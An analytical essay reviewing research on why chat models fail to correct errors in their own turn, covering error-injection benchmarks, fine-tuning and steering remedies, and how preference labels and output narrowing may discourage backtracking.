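A model can have a large blind spot and still recover often. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) emphasise how well ordinary chat models recover. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B changed a number, an operation or a key phrase in that opening, and the original model then finished the solution. In a second version, every model continued the same altered openings, which Llama 3.1 405B had written. All seven models had been post-trained, and two, QwQ and R1, were reasoning models.

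| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, borrowed opening altered | MATH-500, own opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 61.6% |
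| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 90.0% |

The two large chat models recovered in 39% to 54% of cases with no hint that anything was wrong. Sometimes they used the correct value without mentioning the error. In one problem, ice cream came in cartons of 15 servings, and Nemo 12B divided by 15 even though the altered text had 20. In other cases the model acknowledged the error, sometimes only after it had led to an absurd result. In a problem about an apartment building, the altered text had six units per floor instead of the question's eight. Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 67.5 units were occupied, noted that half a unit is impossible, went back to the question and corrected the total.

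These results are closer to Tsui's than the studies' contrasting conclusions suggest. In Self-Correction Bench, Llama 3.3 70B solved 27.5% of the GSM8K problems after an error in its own turn, and Qwen 2.5 72B solved 58.0%. Both studies found that large chat models recover from a substantial share of injected errors in grade-school mathematics and that some small models rarely do. Silver and colleagues treat the recoveries as a sign of a latent ability, while Tsui compares them with the same models' higher accuracy when the error is in the user's message.

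The recovery rates in the table may be somewhat too high. Many of the altered numbers contradicted the question, which the model could still read, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they introduced may be unusually easy to spot. They also asked Llama 3.1 405B for changes that would make the answer wrong, but their procedure did not include a check that each one would.

QwQ recovered in 66.4% of cases when continuing its own opening but in only 24.0% when continuing another model's, which is worse than the large chat models. Its self-checking seems to depend on the text being in its usual format, a weakness R1 did not show.

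### Missing corrections in the training data

To explain why chat models leave these errors standing, Tsui counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction, including "Wait", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of answers for training chat models, the median example contained none of them, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of reasoning texts, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians were 30 and 170.

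The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because they are per example, not per thousand words, and reasoning texts are far longer than chat answers. Words like "However" also have many uses besides correction. s1K-1.1, a small collection of reasoning problems, is an exception to the pattern, with a median of zero. But the difference between zero and 170 is too large for length alone to explain, so the chat data is still not a good source of practice in correction.

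SFT could teach a model to leave its own errors uncorrected. Wherever a correction could begin, the example answer continues to the next step or ends, so the model learns to follow text in its own turn with more text that agrees with it. User messages, however, often contain mistakes, and good example answers point them out. The models' outputs are consistent with this explanation. On the GSM8K problems, they used 179.5% more correction words when the error was the user's than when it was their own.

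The tendency to leave errors standing may come from pretraining rather than from SFT. Base models are already more likely to continue an error than to contradict it, and SFT on flawless answers may simply fail to change that.

### Training on corrections

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning texts from Mixture-of-Thoughts. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Correction improved on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the texts were on other subjects, so the model had probably learned a general habit rather than new facts.

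| Dataset | User's error, before → after | Own turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can shrink when a model gets worse at correcting users, as happened on two of the three datasets. If accuracy on users' errors in GSM8K had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44.3% instead of 34.7%. Most of the improvement is still real, because accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose by 21 to 48 points.

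The experiment shows that a small amount of the right data can restore correction. It is weaker evidence that a lack of corrections in the training data caused the problem. The reasoning texts also differed from ordinary chat answers in length and in how careful their reasoning was, and either difference could have helped.

Two other experiments suggest that the benefit may be narrower than the 76.0% implies. Wu and colleagues trained models to correct injected errors and found that, in Sudoku, they missed most of the errors a model had made itself. Tsui's fine-tuned model was tested only on errors that others had written, so its performance on its own mistakes is unknown. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that start off topic, acknowledge this and begin again. With more of these examples in the training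 data, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. The researchers were disrupting the model's internal activity the whole time it wrote, which may have limited the quality of its second attempts.

### The conversational-role direction and "Wait"

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of $N$ errors, let $h_{\text{own}}$ be the model's internal activity at the last token of the error when it stands in the model's turn, and $h_{\text{user}}$ the activity when it stands in the user's message. The average difference is the conversational-role direction:

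$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own turn shifts its activity toward what it would be if the user had made the error. Subtracting $3d$ raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and adding a multiple of $d$ reduced it to zero. Although $d$ was computed only on GSM8K, subtracting it also raised accuracy on the other two datasets. Qwen's gains were smaller, and on the trivial questions they could be due to chance.

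So the representation of conversational role influences whether these models correct an error, and they could already make the correction without retraining. But on GSM8K, the intervention recovered well under half of the gap for Llama, whose accuracy was 65.2% when the error was the user's. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error. The direction may therefore partly encode whether it is time for a new reply, as well as who wrote the text.

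Adding "Wait" after the error worked better than either the fine-tuning or the steering, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3%. With it, DeepSeek-V3 reached an average accuracy of 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words signal a contrast, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from making a model keep writing when it would have stopped.

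Tsui found that "Wait" barely shifts the model's activity along the conversational-role direction, by an average of 9% of the length of $d$ for Llama and 1% for Qwen. At the layer tested, the two interventions therefore work through nearly separate mechanisms. Tsui suggests that "Wait" relies on an association learned in pretraining, where such words often come before a second look at something. This is plausible, since the word also helps base models.

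None of these tests measured how often a model prompted to correct itself more would change text that was already right. The benchmark, like the Essential AI experiments, contains only items with an error. A developer who added "Wait" to every answer would also need to know how often correct answers get changed.

### Keeping the position fixed and changing the role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, addressed the problem that a model can end its own turn. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and then asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they repeated the claim before that request, in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. Every condition therefore ended with the same request and a new turn for the model.

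Repeating the claim in an outside role made open correction much more common. In 10 of 12 pairings of model and task type, at least one outside role produced a statistically significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B openly rejected 16.7% of the wrong arithmetic claims when only asked to check its work, and 70.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so a second mention alone was not enough to produce the larger increase.

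The role accounted for only part of the gain, since putting the repeated claim in brackets or plain tags, with no role attached, also raised Qwen's rate, to between 33% and 40%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack a practised way to single out and reject a claim in their own reasoning. General warnings that earlier steps might be wrong worked poorly, and two of the three tested made open correction rarer.

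However, the final answers hardly changed. The models often worked out the right result again without mentioning the planted claim, which counts as recovery but not as open correction. The request to check may have been enough to cause this silent recovery. The role did affect the result in another test, which used problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved before. The model adopted the planted claim in 83% of cases when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when it came from outside.

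The researchers tested only 30 problems per combination and chose ones on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted. The percentages therefore apply to cases where correction is already difficult. A probe of the models' final layer did not predict which claims they would correct, so the internal mechanism remains unclear.

### A mathematical account

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a theory of the blind spot based on how a small disturbance in a model's internal state changes as the model writes. A matrix $J_t$ gives the effect of the state at one step on the state at the next, and the product of these matrices, $F_T$, gives the effect of a disturbance at the start of a text on the state at its end. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $F_T$. If $\rho$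 is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes any disturbance die out. The theory's main claim is that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1.

The mathematics of disturbances dying out is standard, but its connection to the blind spot is an assumption. Petrova and Vejsiu treat a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and a user's error as fixed text that the model can inspect. In Self-Correction Bench, however, both errors are fixed text. They therefore assume the difference between the two conditions that their theory is supposed to explain.

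Its explanation of "Wait" also conflicts with its main theorem. According to the theory, a word restores correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. Petrova and Vejsiu explain why "Wait" works by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026. But at 0.95 the theorem rules out a blind spot, so there would be nothing for "Wait" to repair. Where the theorem does predict a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, which they call vacuous.

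They do report higher values of $\rho$ for two chat models with large blind spots (1.22 and 1.31) than for two reasoning models with small ones (0.74 and 0.81). This correlation is worth following up, but the chat and reasoning models were trained too differently for it to show that $\rho$ causes the blind spots.

### Which stage of training is responsible

None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the "base models" in Tsui's comparisons are chat models. The blind spot could come from SFT or preference fine-tuning, or it could already exist in the base model and persist through both. A chat model's greater confidence in its own answers could also contribute.

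The count of correction words suggests that SFT is the more likely cause. One of the five chat collections, UltraFeedback, is also a common source of preference pairs, and its median count is also zero. If neither answer in a pair contains a correction, the label cannot reward or penalise correcting. Training on such pairs could still affect recovery indirectly, through style or confidence, but it cannot teach the model that judges dislike corrections. Tsui argues that people prefer polished answers to ones with visible repairs, and that RLHF passes this preference on to the model. The benchmark does not test that claim, and the word counts do not separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

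Qwen3 offers some evidence that the ability to correct errors is not permanently lost. Its reasoning and non-reasoning modes use the same parameters, yet after errors in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. The model could therefore still correct these errors after post-training.

One experiment followed a related behaviour through the separate training stages and found that DPO helped. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on three board and puzzle games. After a move failed, the transcript showed the move and a message about the failure, and Gumaan measured whether the model became more likely to play that move again. The base model became more likely to repeat it, and the DPO stage removed most of that effect. The experiment covered only one small model, with 20 positions per game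 at each stage. The model was also told that the move had failed, so it did not have to notice the mistake itself.

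## How preference comparisons can penalise backtracking

Preference fine-tuning can discourage backtracking even if judges always pick the better of two answers. Each label records which answer was better but not by how much. Suppose that checking and revising makes an answer slightly worse on most questions, because the text is longer and less tidy, but much better on a few, because it corrects a wrong result. Answers with backtracking then lose most comparisons, even though a model that backtracked would serve its users better overall. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses this argument to explain why RLHF has done less than RLVR to produce reasoning behaviours such as backtracking.

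### Losing most comparisons with the better strategy

In a hypothetical case, a model is given ten questions and cannot predict which are hard. It can answer directly or with backtracking.

| | Value on each of 8 easy questions | Value on each of 2 hard questions | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer with backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 2 |

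Backtracking has the higher total value but loses eight out of ten comparisons. If a reward model gives each style a single score, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the direct style, with its 80% win rate, scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The formula for the ideal solution then divides the odds of backtracking by exp(ln 4/β), which is 4 when β = 1. If the starting model backtracks in 30% of its answers, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.11 and the rate falls to about 9.7%. The average value of an answer drops from 0.83 to 0.81, so fitting the labels has made the model worse.

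If direct answers fail on a share $p$ of the questions, their average value is $1-p$, so backtracking is the better strategy once $p$ exceeds 10%. But it wins most comparisons only once $p$ exceeds 50%. Between 10% and 50%, the labels discourage backtracking even though it is the better strategy. Below 10%, discouraging it is correct because the model rarely needs to backtrack.

The problem would also disappear if the model could recognise the hard questions. Each label is correct for its own question, so the model could learn to answer the eight easy ones directly and backtrack on the other two, for a total of 9.8. Zhao and colleagues argue that models cannot be this selective, because knowing when to backtrack requires knowing when a step is wrong. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to ten reasoning problems, and the vast majority did not correct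 an error. This is a very small sample, but reasoning models commonly do such needless checking.

### Preference learning as an election

The general version of the argument comes from voting theory. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the $m$ candidates and gives $m-1$ points to the first, $m-2$ to the second and so on down to zero. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks its options in the same way when something that influenced the labels is missing from the reward model's input. They define the Borda count of an option $a$ in a set $A$ through the probability $p(a \succ b)$ that a judge prefers it to another option $b$:

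$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a \succ b)$$

One option gets a higher fitted reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The few students who need the information lose far more than the others gain.

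In that example, the missing information is who gave the label. Zhao and colleagues treat the users' questions as the voters and the model's strategies as the candidates, so the same problem can arise with a single judge who never makes a mistake. In the ten-question case, the model has no information about how hard each question is. With only two candidates, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote.

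They also give an example with three questions and three strategies. Strategy A comes first on two questions and last on the third, B does the reverse, and C comes second every time. A gets 4 Borda points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. But if first place is worth 1, second place 0.9 and last place 0, C has a total value of 2.7 and A has 2. C is what voting theorists call a compromise candidate. A Borda count gives a close second the same credit as a distant one.

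### What the lower bound says and assumes

Zhao and colleagues use a simplified model of post-training to show that the problem is not unique to RLHF. In this setup, pretraining has given the language model a fixed set of $m$ skills, and post-training changes only which skill it uses for each query. The language model maps a query $q$ to an internal representation $z = \phi(q)$, and a routing rule $g(z)$ then selects a skill, possibly at random. There are far more possible queries than representations or skills, so many queries share a representation and the language model has to treat them alike. The setup is consistent with the evidence that base models can backtrack but rarely do so unprompted. It leaves out any training that creates or destroys skills.

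The loss they measure is called distortion. As Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distortion compares the best candidate with the one a voting rule selects, in the worst case over all values that fit the voters' rankings. Let $u(q, M(q))$ be the value of model $M$'s answer to $q$. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, Zhao and colleagues prove that some assignment of values exists for which

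$$\frac{\max_{M^*}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M^*(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M(q))\big]} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{m}$$

Here $M$ is the trained model, $M^*$ ranges over the models that a different routing could have produced, and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds even with unlimited, error-free labels gathered during training, so collecting more or fresher comparisons does not remove it.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose there are 100 skills and ten groups of queries, mixed so evenly that the model cannot learn any routing that separates them. Queries in group 1 rank skill 1 first, queries in group 2 rank skill 2 first, and so on. The algorithm takes these rankings as input and sets how often to use each skill. For any representation, at least one of the ten top-ranked skills is used no more than 10% of the time.

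Suppose this neglected skill is worth 1 to its own group and every other skill is worth nothing to that group, while the other nine groups get 0.01 from any skill. (Tiny differences between the values keep the rankings as they were.) The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the neglected skill would average 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, almost six times as much. The algorithm could not have identified the valuable skill from the rankings, because they would have been the same if another skill had been the valuable one.

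This worst-case result shows that a harmful assignment of values exists for every algorithm, but not that real tasks have such values or that the neglected skill would be backtracking. Nobody knows how many separate skills a language model has, and we can learn little from the square root about a choice between only two styles. The theorem is therefore relevant to recovery only if backtracking is a compromise candidate, slightly disadvantageous on most questions and very valuable on some.

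Zhao and colleagues support that premise with an experiment on 25 questions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, by disturbing each model's text as it wrote.

| Disturbance every 100 tokens | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% correct | 56% correct |
| Insert "not" | 28% | 56% |
| Insert "\*MEOW\*" | 28% | 44% |
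| Delete five characters | 24% | 48% |

The reasoning model stayed more accurate throughout, although "\*MEOW\*" lowered both models' accuracy by 12 points. The comparison does not isolate backtracking, because stray words are unlike reasoning errors. The two models also differ in their starting model, since DeepSeek distilled its model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Whether disagreement reveals how much an answer matters

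Defenders of RLHF can reply that disagreement in the labels does indicate how strongly one answer is preferred, because under the Bradley–Terry model, judges split more evenly the closer two answers are in value.

In the ten-question case, the reply holds if judges follow the formula, with the table's values as rewards. They would choose the direct answer only 52.5% of the time on easy questions and the answer with backtracking 71.1% of the time on hard ones. Backtracking would then win 52.2% of all comparisons, and training would favour it. Training penalises backtracking when judges consistently prefer the direct answer on easy questions, even though it is only slightly better.

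There are reasons to expect such consistency. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. People agree equally on both, although the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so disagreement about that pair cannot be observed directly.

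The exact form of the disagreement also matters. Zhao and colleagues consider judges who choose each answer with a probability proportional to its value, rather than to the exponential of its value, as in the usual formula. Values of 1 and 0.5 then produce the same labels as values of 0.01 and 0.005, so the data contain no information about which questions are important. The worst possible loss then grows in proportion to $m$.

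### The labelling experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a judge would penalise backtracking, using 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a chat model, wrote ten answers to each question. Among the correct answers to each, the researchers looked for one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then judged the answers in place of a human annotator. Its prompt was either a standard set of instructions, modelled on those for InstructGPT, or a minimal request to say which answer was better.

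The main comparison was between the longest answer with backtracking and the shortest answer without it. A second comparison used the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length. Each cell shows how often each answer was chosen, as a percentage, with the backtracking answer first. Some rows do not add up to 100%.

| Pair | Instructions | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with, shortest without | Standard | 22% / 78% | 41% / 52% |
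| Longest with, shortest without | Minimal | 6% / 94% | 30% / 70% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 28% / 72% | 44% / 56% |
| Shortest of each | Minimal | 22% / 78% | 30% / 70% |

The judge preferred the answer without backtracking in every row, and answer length explains only part of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a judge that reasons at length, was no more favourable to backtracking, choosing the answer without it in 74% to 78% of the LiveBench pairs.

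The evidence is much stronger for MATH than for LiveBench. The LiveBench figure of 41% is impossible with 50 pairs, so some questions must have lacked a suitable pair. The LiveBench percentages fit a total of 27 pairs, in which case 52% and 41% would be 14 pairs and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both answers in every pair were correct, so backtracking gave no advantage in accuracy and could only add length and clutter. The experiment corresponds to the easy questions in the ten-question case. In a real preference dataset, some direct answers would be wrong, and a judge who noticed would choose the corrected answer. How far the labels penalise backtracking overall depends on how common such pairs are, which the experiment did not measure.

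The judge may also have penalised muddled writing. The researchers generated the answers at a very high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and they identified backtracking by phrases such as "However" and "Let me check". A muddled answer that happened to end correctly would count as backtracking under that rule. The researchers also did not train a model on these labels, so the experiment shows the judge's preference but not how much it would change a model's behaviour.

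### How people and reward models score visible corrections

No published study appears to have asked people to choose between matched answers with and without a visible correction. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of whole reasoning texts. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a study in which 100 people rated explanations of answers to questions about events that overlap in time. Each person saw only one kind of explanation: R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a correct derivation produced by a program.

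Readers rated R1's reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, and the other kinds between 4.2 and 4.9. They also rated it 4.58 for frustration, while none of the others scored above 2.42. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on the different texts, three of the models were most accurate after training on R1's reasoning. Text that people dislike reading can therefore be the most useful for training. But R1's texts are also long and repetitive, so we can't conclude from the ratings that people object to the corrections themselves.

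Backtracking makes an answer longer, so annotators' preference for long answers might protect it, but some newer reward models penalise length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still lists a preference for longer responses among the known biases of both model judges and reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on correct solutions to grade-school problems that they had expanded from about 171 to 477 words. The oldest model favoured the long versions, while several recent ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these recent models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

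The same study tested hedging, which, like backtracking, expresses doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also gave higher scores to confident wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier findings of negative scores for hedged statements and takes them as a sign of bias in human preference data. Unlike a hedge, a completed correction ends with a definite claim. The results make it plausible that reward models penalise the "wait", but they do not show whether a successful correction offsets the penalty.

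Some model judges favour an answer that appears to come from second thoughts. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) placed the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two candidate answers. This shifted DeepSeek judges toward the second answer, apparently because they treated it as a revision of the first. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this "superficial reflection" in a benchmark of judging errors. The finding does not directly apply to corrections within a single answer, because the phrase stood between two separate ones, but it suggests that some judges may not share Gemini 2.0 Pro's bias against backtracking.

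Step-by-step labels can also leave a repair unrewarded. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to find the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines every partial solution after the first error as incorrect, even if a later step corrects the error. Other methods score a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. A wrong step then looks correct whenever the model repairs it later, so *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) removes successes that came from self-correction. Both choices make sense for locating errors, but using such labels to reward the whole text would give repaired and failed solutions similar rewards.

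### Training on preferences for less reflection

Nobody has trained a model on the labels from the Gemini experiment, but other researchers have used preference pairs that favour shorter reasoning. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) trained QwQ-32B-Preview, which often solves a problem several times over, to prefer answers cut off after the first correct solution. This shortened its responses the most but lowered its accuracy on MATH500. Training it to prefer answers that kept one more round of reflection gave results 1.4% better, and this version maintained accuracy on harder tests while using fewer tokens.

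The choice of questions also matters. *SKIP* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences for shorter reasoning. One set of pairs came only from problems on which the model had first reached a wrong answer and later a correct one. Dropping the requirement for an earlier wrong answer shortened the model's outputs further but significantly reduced its accuracy. The paper suggests that easy questions taught the model "lazy thinking habits". This explanation matches the ten-question case, in which labels from easy questions train the model out of a strategy it needs for hard ones.

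Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) reports slightly better reasoning performance after length-reducing training on difficult problems. Much of the reflection in such models corrects nothing, so preference training can remove a good deal of it without harm. These studies measured overall accuracy, not accuracy after an error, so they do not show whether the models lost any ability to recover.

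### Ways to protect backtracking

The simplest remedy is to change the annotators' instructions. Gemini 2.0 Pro penalised backtracking less under the standard instructions than under the minimal ones, although neither set was written to protect it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a grading prompt that explicitly tells the grader to accept phrases such as "let me check that" and "actually". Zhao and colleagues object that this approach requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to protect. That is a serious problem for strategies nobody has identified yet, but much less of one for backtracking, because its value is now well known.

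Annotators can also declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the ten-question case, this would turn the eight narrow losses into ties and leave two wins for backtracking. This works when a rough distinction between success and failure is enough, but it discards the small differences in quality that preference data capture well.

Another option is to hide the reasoning from annotators. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, write out their reasoning but show people only a summary, as Bhambri and colleagues note. Annotators who see only the final answer cannot mark down corrections made before it. This works only for reasoning models, because a chat model has no separate reasoning text and its corrections remain visible to annotators.

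The most general remedy is graded feedback, also called cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model. In their proof, one model does better on one prompt and a second model does better on another. The comparison labels are the same whichever prompt matters more, so any algorithm that uses only those labels must choose the same model in both cases and will be wrong in one.

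They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, and the annotators said that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary label. If $w$ is the stated amount for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, training fits the reward $r$ by minimising the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

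In the ten-question case, annotators would report a preference of 0.1 for the direct answer on eight questions and 0.9 for backtracking on the other two. Backtracking would then lead by 0.1 on average. With β = 1, its rate would rise from 30% to about 32%, whereas ordinary comparisons would cut it to 9.7%.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the method on Mistral-7B after SFT, using a version of DPO adapted to the graded labels. On new pairs, the resulting model chose the preferred answer about as often as one trained with standard DPO, 51.6% against 51.1% of the time. When they weighted each pair by the stated amount, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. Standard DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Graded labels thus shifted the training from style toward substance. The experiment did not measure backtracking, but this shift should help it if judges dislike backtracking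 mainly for its style.

A limited amount of graded feedback may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with graded judgements, the number of which grows only with the square of log $m$. The rule keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor, however many skills there are. That result comes from ordinary elections, which have no routing step, and it assumes that the grades reflect true value.

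Badly chosen grades can discourage backtracking just as comparisons do. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains models to withdraw unsafe text. It gives +1 for a clean answer or a successful and necessary correction, −0.5 for a needless correction and −1 for an unsafe answer left uncorrected. This rewards a model for learning when to backtrack. But suppose a model cannot tell when a correction is needed, and must either always backtrack or never do so. Never backtracking then scores higher on average unless over 43% of the model's answers are unsafe, even if every necessary correction would succeed.

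## Whether a narrower range of outputs hinders recovery

Preference fine-tuning could weaken recovery by reducing the variety of a model's outputs, even if judges never penalized corrections. Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations. After a wrong step, base models already give more probability to continuing the error than to contradicting it, so continuations that reconsider the step may be among those lost.

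### The branching factor

The branching factor measures this concentration as the effective number of plausible next tokens. It comes from the entropy $H_t$ of each next-token distribution, averaged over a text of $N$ tokens:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If $k$ tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the branching factor is $k$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 and the branching factor is about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.375 and the branching factor is about 1.5.

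Suppose a model has just made a mistake and can continue with it, restate it or reconsider it. The last row of the table assumes that the model faces this choice five times, with the same probabilities each time.

| | Before narrowing | Narrowed toward carrying on | Narrowed toward reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the error on | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Restate it | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reconsider it | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
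| Branching factor | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reconsiders at least once in five chances | 67% | 10% | over 99% |

The two narrowed models have the same branching factor, but one almost always reconsiders and the other rarely does. We therefore cannot tell how a fall in the branching factor affects recovery without knowing which continuation became more likely.

The branching factor also doesn't show where in a text the model has choices. A model that is equally likely to choose any of four first tokens but has only one option for the second has a branching factor of 2, and so does a model with two equally likely options at each step. Only the second model could still change course after its first token. The measure also counts different wordings of the same idea, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", as separate branches. A model that stopped using one of these and used the other instead would have a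 lower branching factor but reconsider just as often.

### How much post-training narrows outputs, and at which stage

The main measurements come from *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), which compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with the finished chat models, using 50 sampled answers per prompt on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times as high. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the chat model.

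Their "aligned" models had been through both SFT and preference fine-tuning, so these figures do not separate the two. For a few models with public checkpoints, Yang and colleagues measured the stages separately on story writing. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13B model DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT. In another openly documented series, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then lowered it to about 2.17.

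Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through two versions of its post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
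| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model's SFT data came from only two teachers, which probably explains the steep first drop. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and restored some of the diversity, so its −38 is a net figure. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity on average. Preference fine-tuning narrows outputs, but the amount depends on how much diversity remains after SFT. If narrowing harmed recovery, SFT would often account for more of the harm than preference fine-tuning.

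Some of the narrowing is the removal of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they compared only correct answers with one another, 57% to 64% of the narrowing remained on mathematics and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. However, they removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover variety in final answers and not in the steps where a recovery would happen.

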